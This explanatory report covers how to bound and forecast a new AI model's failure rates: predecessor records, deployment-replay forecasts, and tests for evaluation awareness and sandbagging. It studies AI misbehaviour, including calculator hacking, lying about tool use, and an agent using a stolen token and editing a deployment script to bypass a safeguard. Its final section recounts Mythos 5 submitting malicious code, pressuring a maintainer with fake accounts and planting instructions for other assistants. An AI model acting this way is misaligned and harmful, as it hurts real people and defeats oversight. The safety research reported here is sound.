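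Forecasting makes better use of limited time but is less certain. An outside tester with 70,000 runs in a week could try 700 prompts 100 times each. Extrapolating the results to 100 times as many prompts, as Jones and colleagues did from 900 prompts, would give a forecast for the worst of 70,000 prompts. A month of testing would extend the forecast to about 300,000 prompts. A developer that can read the probabilities directly from the model could cover far more in the same time, which is a good reason to give outside testers that access too.

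## Does the old model's record count for the new one?

A developer knows far more about the model it is replacing than about the new one, because the old model may have handled billions of conversations while the new one has had a few weeks of tests. The developer might argue that the new model must be safe because the old one was safe in use and the new one is better. If that is right, the developer can skip much of the testing that a completely unfamiliar model would need.

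Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much the old system's record should count when safety-critical software is replaced. Their standard example is a nuclear plant whose operators replace an emergency shutdown system with a supposedly better one that does the same job in the same plant.

### What a 5% doubt does

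Suppose that the old model fails on 1 request in 10,000, and that an assessor knows this exactly. Call this failure rate p. The assessor is 95% confident that the new model is no worse, and this confidence is c. If the new model is no worse, its failure rate is at most p. If it is worse, nothing the assessor knows limits how much worse, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a model that fails every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the highest expected failure rate:

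c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

1 − 0.95 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.05

The bound is about 5%, or 500 times the old model's failure rate. It is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and nearly all of it comes from a small chance that the new model fails far more often than that. An assessor can therefore accept the bound without believing that the new model fails on one request in twenty.

Even complete confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one would lower the bound only to p. An assessor who doesn't know how much better the new model is must allow for no improvement.

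In practice, the old model's failure rate is uncertain too. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, then in the worst case this 1% doubt adds to the 5% doubt about the new model, and the bound rises to about 6%.

### Adding a thousand clean tests

Even a few clean tests make a total disaster very unlikely. To combine tests with the old record, Littlewood and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities as test results come in. Few assessors can justify such a detailed starting belief. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, here p and c, and the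 method finds the worst result that any starting belief consistent with those statements could produce.

In this case the worst starting belief has only two points. It gives a 95% probability to a failure rate of exactly p, and 5% to some higher rate, z. A model that failed every time would be caught by the first test, and a model barely worse than the old one would hardly raise the average, so the most damaging z lies in between. The paper's equation for it is z = (1 + n × bound) ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of clean tests. For 1,000 tests, solving this together with the bound gives z ≈ 0.00112, or about 1 in 900. The rest is arithmetic:

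- Chance of 1,000 clean tests at rate p: 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905
- Chance of 1,000 clean tests at rate z: 0.99888¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.326
- Weight of the first case: 0.95 × 0.905 ≈ 0.860
- Weight of the second case: 0.05 × 0.326 ≈ 0.016
- Updated probabilities, after dividing by the total: 98.1% and 1.9%
- Expected failure rate: 0.981 × 0.0001 + 0.019 × 0.00112 ≈ 0.00012

A thousand clean tests therefore lower the bound from 5% to about 1.2 in 10,000. Without the old record, the same tests would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 3 in 1,000 is a limit and the 1.2 in 10,000 is an average, but the old record clearly helps a lot if the 95% is justified.

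The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives these bounds, in failures per 10,000 requests:

| Confidence that the new model is no worse | No tests | 100 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 29 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 500 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A modest number of tests makes up for a lot of doubt about whether the old model's record applies to the new one. With only 50% confidence that it does, 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound on the new model's failure rate within a factor of four of the old model's rate. The tests must be independent and representative of real use.

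However, no number of clean tests brings the bound below 1 in 10,000, because the new model might be exactly as reliable as the old one. To bring it lower, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than p. In one of the paper's examples, 10,000 clean tests leave the bound at 1 in 1,000. It falls to about 1 in 27,000 if the assessor can also justify a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, though this is hardly possible to justify for a large language model.

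### Why the old estimate is a poor starting point

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is better than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use the estimate of the old system's failure rate as the starting belief about the new one and then update it with the new tests. The method seems cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

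Suppose the old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the new model passes 5,000 tests. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. An assessor who starts from the old estimate can therefore nearly rule out the higher rate, and would expect the new model to fail about 1.7 times in 100,000 requests.

But the new model could also be somewhere in between. Perhaps the old model failed once in 1,000 requests and the new one fails once in 3,800. That improvement is consistent with the assessor's certainty, and such a model has about a 27% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. This possibility raises the expected failure rate to about 6.6 in 100,000, nearly four times the earlier estimate. The mistake is easy to miss because the two approaches give the same answer before any tests, and the earlier estimate becomes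 too optimistic only as clean results accumulate.

One of the paper's own examples shows a similar gap. The estimate for the old system averages about 1 in 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The conservative bound is then 1 in 38,000, while starting from the old estimate gives about 1 in 112,000.

### Where the confidence could come from

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several reasons to believe that a new system is no worse than the old one. One of the best is that engineers have added a safety monitor and changed nothing else. The new system can then fail only where the old one would also have failed, except in rare cases where the monitor itself causes a failure. An AI developer that puts an extra filter around an unchanged model comes close to this, if only harmful answers count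 as failures.

Repairs give weaker grounds for believing that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one, because a repair sometimes introduces a new fault. The assessor can estimate this risk from how often similar repairs have made things worse. A better development process also gives grounds, but only for expecting its products to be better in general. The new system may be an unusually poor product of a good process, or the old one an unusually good product of a worse process. The case for a newly trained model rests mostly on its development process, since retraining can change its behaviour anywhere.

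A developer would therefore need to know how often its new models have turned out worse on the hazard in question. If one successor in ten has, 95% confidence is too high. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks, for example, but a few known cases don't show how often this happens. The developer would also need a separate figure for each hazard, because a model can improve on one and get worse on another.

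A longer clean record for the old system can increase the testing that the new one needs. Salako and colleagues calculated this for a limit of one failure in 100 million, roughly the rate of fatal accidents per mile for human drivers. When the assessor was 95% confident that the new system was no worse than the old one, the old record helped most at around 500 million clean runs. Beyond that the benefit shrank, and with an extremely long record the new system needed an enormous number of clean tests. This happens because the better the old system is shown to be, the harder it is to match. In the worst case, the assessor's doubt is concentrated on the possibility that the old system was superb and the new one is not.

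These methods also apply to systems that rely on machine learning. A 2022 paper co-written by Salako and Strigini considers one example, self-driving cars. These cars change often, so a valid way to carry over earlier experience would save a great deal of road testing.

### Equivalence in law

Regulators in other industries already have rules for replacements. Among the strictest is the international standard IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They understand why people consider this too harsh, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability.

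Littlewood and colleagues cite two more permissive standards. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's simplified 510(k) approval process, the maker of a new medical device must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires changes to be "globally at least equivalent", meaning the railway must be at least as safe afterwards as before. The word "globally" suggests that a gain in one place could offset a loss in another. The device standard compares products rather than levels of safety, so more depends on what counts as similar.

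Neither phrase specifies how safe the old system must have been (p in the formula above) or how sure the assessor must be of the comparison (c). A device equivalent to a mediocre one is also mediocre, and a 5% doubt that the two are equivalent can matter far more than the old device's failure rate.

The EU's code for advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a similar rule but applies it to one risk at a time. A model can be a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it has been through the code's full risk assessment, or if it was already on the market when the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model's characteristics well and have no other reason to think the risk is unacceptable.

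A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It has no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

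A developer whose model qualifies can skip independent outside evaluation of that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study it after release. The developer must justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A new flagship would rarely qualify for the exemption, because developers build flagships to score higher. It suits smaller and cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna. In the argument about the shutdown system, "better" means that the system fails less often. Developers usually call a new model better because it can do more, and under the code that added capability counts against treating the model as equivalent.

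A weakness of the third condition is that it covers only known differences. SecureBio, for example, needed a dedicated test to find that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. A smaller model with the same fault might have met all three conditions, because capability benchmarks don't measure refusals.

Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. If a developer replaces a model ten times and is 95% confident each time that the new one is no worse, it can be only about 60% confident that all ten judgements were right, assuming independent errors. The code should limit such chains, because a reference model released since the code was published must itself have gone through the full assessment.

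### When the successor can do more

Littlewood and colleagues assume in their calculations that the system's job and surroundings stay the same. They note that the same mathematics covers the reverse case, in which engineers move unchanged software to surroundings they believe are no more demanding. Engineers believed this when they reused the Ariane IV rocket's inertial platform, part of its guidance system, in the Ariane V. They were wrong, and the Ariane V's first flight failed in 1996.

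A successor model is a different system, and people often use it differently too, giving it new tools, longer tasks and problems the old model could not handle. The old failure rate was measured on the old mix of requests, so even a perfect estimate of it would not apply to the new use.

The old model may also have a clean record because it lacked the ability to do harm. A model that knows too little to help design a pathogen won't do so, however weak its safeguards are. Months of safe service by GPT-5.6 Sol would be little evidence that the same software confinements would hold GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at breaking out of them.

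One remedy is to divide the requests into familiar and new ones. Suppose 90% of the new model's requests resemble the old model's and 10% involve a new tool. The old record can support a claim only about the 90%. However good that record was, a developer that knew nothing about the other 10% would have to allow for an overall failure rate of 10% or more. But if 3,000 tests of the new tool produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate there probably below 1 in 1,000, which would add at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. So the developer learns more from testing new kinds of request than from retesting familiar ones, as long as it can tell them apart. A more capable model's failures may also do more damage, even if they are no more frequent.

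### Predicting a new model's scores

Developers might save time by predicting a new model's results from a few tests, and they can do this surprisingly well for benchmarks of ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Two underlying numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that the models shared.

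To imitate a new release, researchers took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only data on models released before it, plus a few of its own scores chosen at random. For the typical model, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The method is somewhat less accurate than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with no error. Some models may have had little more than 20 scores, so ten known scores could be nearly half of a model's total.

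In a separate test, the method ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. That is accurate enough to decide which expensive tests to run first. A safety claim needs far more precision, because an error of 4.8 percentage points is about 480 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The predictions are also least accurate where a developer would most need them. Errors were larger when the data included no recent models or no earlier model with a similar pattern of scores, so scores for a model unlike its predecessors are especially hard to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that running a benchmark can reveal things a predicted score cannot, such as where a model fails and whether its training data included the questions. Predicted scores would not qualify a developer for the EU code's exemption either, because the code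 requires the developer to have run the benchmarks. The predictions would be more useful for checking actual results. If a new model's score is far from the prediction, testers should find out why.

### Abilities that slip between releases

A higher overall score can hide a loss in one area. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked for such shifts in 34 models from ten developers, using one coding benchmark and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Models that scored higher in coding usually scored higher in science too, with ten more points in coding going with about five more in science on average. Amin then measured how far each model's science score was from what its coding score would predict.

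DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the trend to 4.7 below it over four releases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the trend, while Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.5 points above it. Amin takes this as a sign that developers shift their emphasis between coding and reasoning from one release to the next.

This is weak evidence that abilities get worse. A model can beat its predecessor on both benchmarks and still fall relative to the trend if its coding improves much more than its science. Even Sonnet's result is within the normal range, since about 95% of models should fall within 16 points of the trend. Sonnet and Opus are also separate product lines, so Opus 4.6 was not simply Sonnet's replacement. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points without any retraining when it was given more computing power to answer the same questions. A difference between two releases may come partly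 from the settings each developer chose to report.

Developers could produce much better evidence themselves by running the same safety tests on the old and new models with the same settings, and recording every measure on which the new one did worse, including small declines that did not stop the release. After a dozen releases, a developer would have a basis for judging how confident to be that the next model is no worse, at least on the hazards it tests.

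## Can failures in use be forecast before release?

A developer can test a new model on the old model's conversations, even though it can't rely on the old model's safety record. OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which the company described in June 2026, replays those conversations with the new model before release and counts the bad answers. The developer can use these counts to forecast how often each kind of failure will happen, then check the forecast against real use after release.

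### How the replay works

In the version that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, the developer goes through five steps:

1. It takes a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the old model, removes identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. It discards the old model's answer and has the new model write one, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
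3. It runs an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. It adds any new kind to its list, freezes the instructions that a grading model will use for each kind, and counts the failures. These counts are the forecast.
5. After release, it applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

If the developer changed the grading instructions between the last two steps, it could not tell whether a failure had become more common or the grader had become stricter.

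The sample contains whatever users happened to ask, so the failures it reveals depend on how many conversations the developer replays and how well it audits them. By the rule of three, replaying 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 3 answers in 100,000. A developer with more computing power can replay more, but a larger sample doesn't help if the audit misses the failure.

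There is little evidence that the audit works. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers, and an audit of real conversations after release found none. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and the researchers assumed that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. They had only one success to support this assumption, in which the audit found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking in a simulation they ran after OpenAI already knew about the problem.

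### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. A grading model checked them for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

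The researchers first asked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with a standard OpenAI test that uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had behaved badly. These prompts covered nine kinds of harmful content, giving 27 cases across three changes of model.

| Correct predictions | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13 cases) | Smaller change (14 cases) | All 27 cases |
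|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Difficult prompts | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, which matter most to developers. On the small changes, it did little better than chance. Developers can't know before release which group a failure belongs to, so they can trust any one prediction less than the 12 out of 13 result implies.

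The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change all three times, and the researchers counted each prediction as wrong. Those are three of the test's six misses on large changes, and harder extremism prompts might have done better. The simulation missed only one large change. It predicted that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers. The difficult prompts got this wrong too.

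### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts and scoring rule in advance. The rule penalised a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual results, and common failures tended to count for more. OpenAI compared the simulation with other forecasts, including a baseline that assumed each failure would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation forecast better overall.

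The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Kind of failure | Simulation's forecast | Plain guess (GPT-5.2's rate) | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
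| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Compared with the plain guess, the simulation did best at forecasting lying about tools and worst at forecasting fabricated facts. Its second-worst result was on calculator hacking, but even without that category the plain guess would have been slightly better overall. The forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of failure, which is the more dangerous mistake, and too high for seven.

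The simple guess that a failure rate will stay the same is hard to improve on, because many rates hardly change between models and the guess starts from a rate measured in the real product. The simulation came closer than this guess in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

Only OpenAI's first set of forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026, came before the release of GPT-5.4. OpenAI then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues report all three stages. The corrected forecasts beat the difficult prompts on six of nine kinds of harmful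 content, with a p-value of 0.047, which the researchers say should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either rival method.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 tended to do sums in its browser tool and present them as searches. OpenAI classes this behavior, called calculator hacking, as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Even if the sum is right, the user gets a false impression of where the answer came from.

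The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted 17 cases per million answers, but the actual rate was 352 per million. It also got the direction of change wrong. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behaviour became three times as common.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests were then the same as in real use, so a large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the conditions of the simulation. They also compared this replay with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations, and found that the change of conversations never shifted a rate by a factor of more than about 2.5. The errors from the conversations and from the simulated conditions multiply, so the simulated conditions must account for a factor of at least eight in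 the calculator hacking forecast.

The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this problem. If they are right, this is good news, because developers can correct their own software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. Developers can also check for this kind of error before a release by rerunning the old model on its own past conversations.

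Even a perfect simulation would leave some forecasting error, because failure rates change while a model is in use. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The study sampled conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

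### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how the company used the method for a later release. OpenAI first replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and found a median error of a factor of 1.2, small enough to be mostly due to chance. It then replayed the same conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations.

Comparing one simulation with another can cancel errors that affect both models equally. In the earlier study, for example, the simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Applying the simulated 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its real rate. For sexual content, however, the same correction would have made the forecast worse.

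OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. Only two changes were statistically significant. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI decided that the increase did not materially change the model's risk because the rate was still low. The test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories, so either change may not be real.

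OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it could not fairly compare them with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much since then. The company said it would prioritize such checks in future system cards. Improving the simulation between releases is sensible, but outsiders have less reason to trust new forecasts if earlier ones were never checked.

### Agents and simulated tools

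An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because a single task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, websites and other systems. Those systems will have changed by the time of the replay. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, such as deleted data.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this *tool simulator* writes the response that the real system might have given. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. They gave the simulator four aids:

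- the record of the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past commands and the responses to them;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A judge model was then given two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still detect differences. In a similar test for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, according to OpenAI.

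The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. This is evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but it is a weaker test than forecasting a new model's behaviour and then checking the forecast.

OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks for Astra shows what the method can catch. In one task, an employee asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. In another, a safeguard blocked the release of code from an unreviewed branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. Serious flags were about half as common overall as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common, which a developer looking only at the total would have missed.

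OpenAI could replay only tasks whose files it could recover, so the results may not fully represent even its own staff's use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to users' private conversations with a company's models, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using public ones in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Both are OpenAI researchers who also worked on the main study. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access and agreed to let the collectors publish what they wrote.

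In the main study, replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models gave forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations were with much older models. A replay can therefore reveal a fault that the original conversations did not contain.

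Some errors were much larger than the average, though. Across the five models Sheahan and Carroll tested, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better on a given kind of failure were correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so the sample has little in common with long coding tasks.

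Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and a grader may need it to tell a lie from an honest mistake. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance. For one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain, the error roughly tripled.

Anyone can replay public conversations, unlike private ones, to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. In 53 of the 55 pairs of these eleven models, both methods rated the same model as better.

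This agreement could mean that everyday faults are a sign of more dangerous tendencies. It could also mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about severe risks. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

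Other researchers can repeat the WildChat replays, but only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check the forecasts for its models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same check on their own data. Until they do, it is unclear how well WildChat works for other developers' models, since its conversations all came from people using OpenAI's.

### Rare failures, new uses and first products

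Replay is a poor way to find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That could help with a rare failure on a familiar kind of request, but it can't find one that arises only from requests nobody has made yet.

New uses are a more basic problem, because people will ask a more capable successor for different things. In the study, changing conversations caused only small errors, by a factor of 2.5 or less, but the study covered only successive GPT-5 models in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in capability. Attacks pose the same problem, because past conversations include only jailbreaks people had already tried. OpenAI therefore uses the method alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

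Each replay also covers only one answer. A new model might harm a lonely user by gradually encouraging dependence over many exchanges, and a replay could miss this because the previous model wrote all the earlier answers. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts, so this limitation may matter less than it seems.

The forecasts also depend on the grader. If it misses a kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will match the rate measured after release, but both will be too low. Graders detect some deception by reading the model's reasoning, which was less revealing in Astra than in earlier models. A successful forecast therefore shows that the developer can predict what its graders will report, which may differ from what the model does.

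A company launching its first product has no past conversations to replay. It could start with conversations from WildChat, but it would have no failure rates from its own product with which to measure the forecast's errors. An established developer has much the same problem when it moves into a new kind of product, for example from chatbots to agents that run a customer's accounts. Either company could first release the product to a small group of users, then replay their conversations with each later version. But early users may not be typical, and the company would still have to release the first version to them without a forecast.

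## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

Replaying past conversations shows how a new model responds to real user requests. Most safety tests use invented situations instead, and a good result in one is worth much less if the model behaves differently with real users.

A test can mislead in three ways. The model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and change its behaviour. The testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability (*elicitation*). Or the model may deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

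### One result, several explanations

In a simulated hacking test that AISI ran in 2026, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But the models gave different reasons for stopping, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. That is more reassuring, but the newer Claude models often suspected that AISI was testing their conduct, and they might act differently without that suspicion.

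Weak elicitation is usually the easiest of the three problems to detect, because the score rises when testers give the model more time, better tools or expert help, as with GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour browser attack. In 153 of its 200 runs in AISI's hacking test, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it can handle at once before it had used all its turns. It tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, and the researchers think the rate could be higher in longer tests.

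Testers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running the same task with and without the signs of a test and comparing what the model does. A model's remark that it is probably being tested is weaker evidence, since the model may act the same way regardless.

Sandbagging is the hardest to establish. Testers might suspect it if a model does much worse than an older, weaker one, or if it fails only on problems where a high score would have consequences, such as tighter safeguards. Extra training on correct answers can bring out an ability the model was holding back, but it can also bring out one that the testers had failed to elicit. Once the ability is visible, testers can judge what the model can do largely without knowing which of these happened, but the answer greatly affects how far they should trust the model's other results.

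Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but its listed limitations include that they may be stronger than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common. The report also treats sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophic harm, but judges it likely to be mitigated.

### How well GPT-5.2 recognised tests

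Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 using transcripts of the model taking ordinary tests, talking with real users and answering replayed conversations. They showed each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search the original reasoning for statements that the model was taking an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will oversee or judge the model.

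| Source of the transcript | Classed as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

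Across all the traditional tests, including two private ones, the copy of GPT-5.2 classed 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests, so keeping a test secret was not enough to disguise it. The model seemed to rely largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

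If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a model with these error rates would class about 55 of every 1,000 conversations as tests, and about 54 of those would be real. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it classed a conversation as a test would also change it with many ordinary users.

However, the ability to recognise a test does not show that a model behaves differently in one. The copy that sorted the transcripts had instructions to look for tests, while the copy that took the tests had other work to do and may never have considered whether it was being tested. On SWE-Bench, the sorting copy recognised every transcript as a test, but the model taking the test never wrote that it was in an alignment test. Recognising a test may also make no difference to what a model does. For example, a model that knows a mathematics problem comes from an exam still has to solve it.

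The monitors judged that awareness and metagaming affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is some evidence of changed behaviour, but it relies on another model's reading of GPT-5.2's reasoning. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the information a model has about its situation and observing what it does. AISI ran such an experiment after one of its tests went wrong.

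### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI had set several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To see what the models could do, it had left internet access on and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

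In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, its main failure was mistaking reality for a simulation, and it might have stopped if it had known the people were real.

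Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation. In long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the outside world's responses so that no one could be harmed. The researchers also asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

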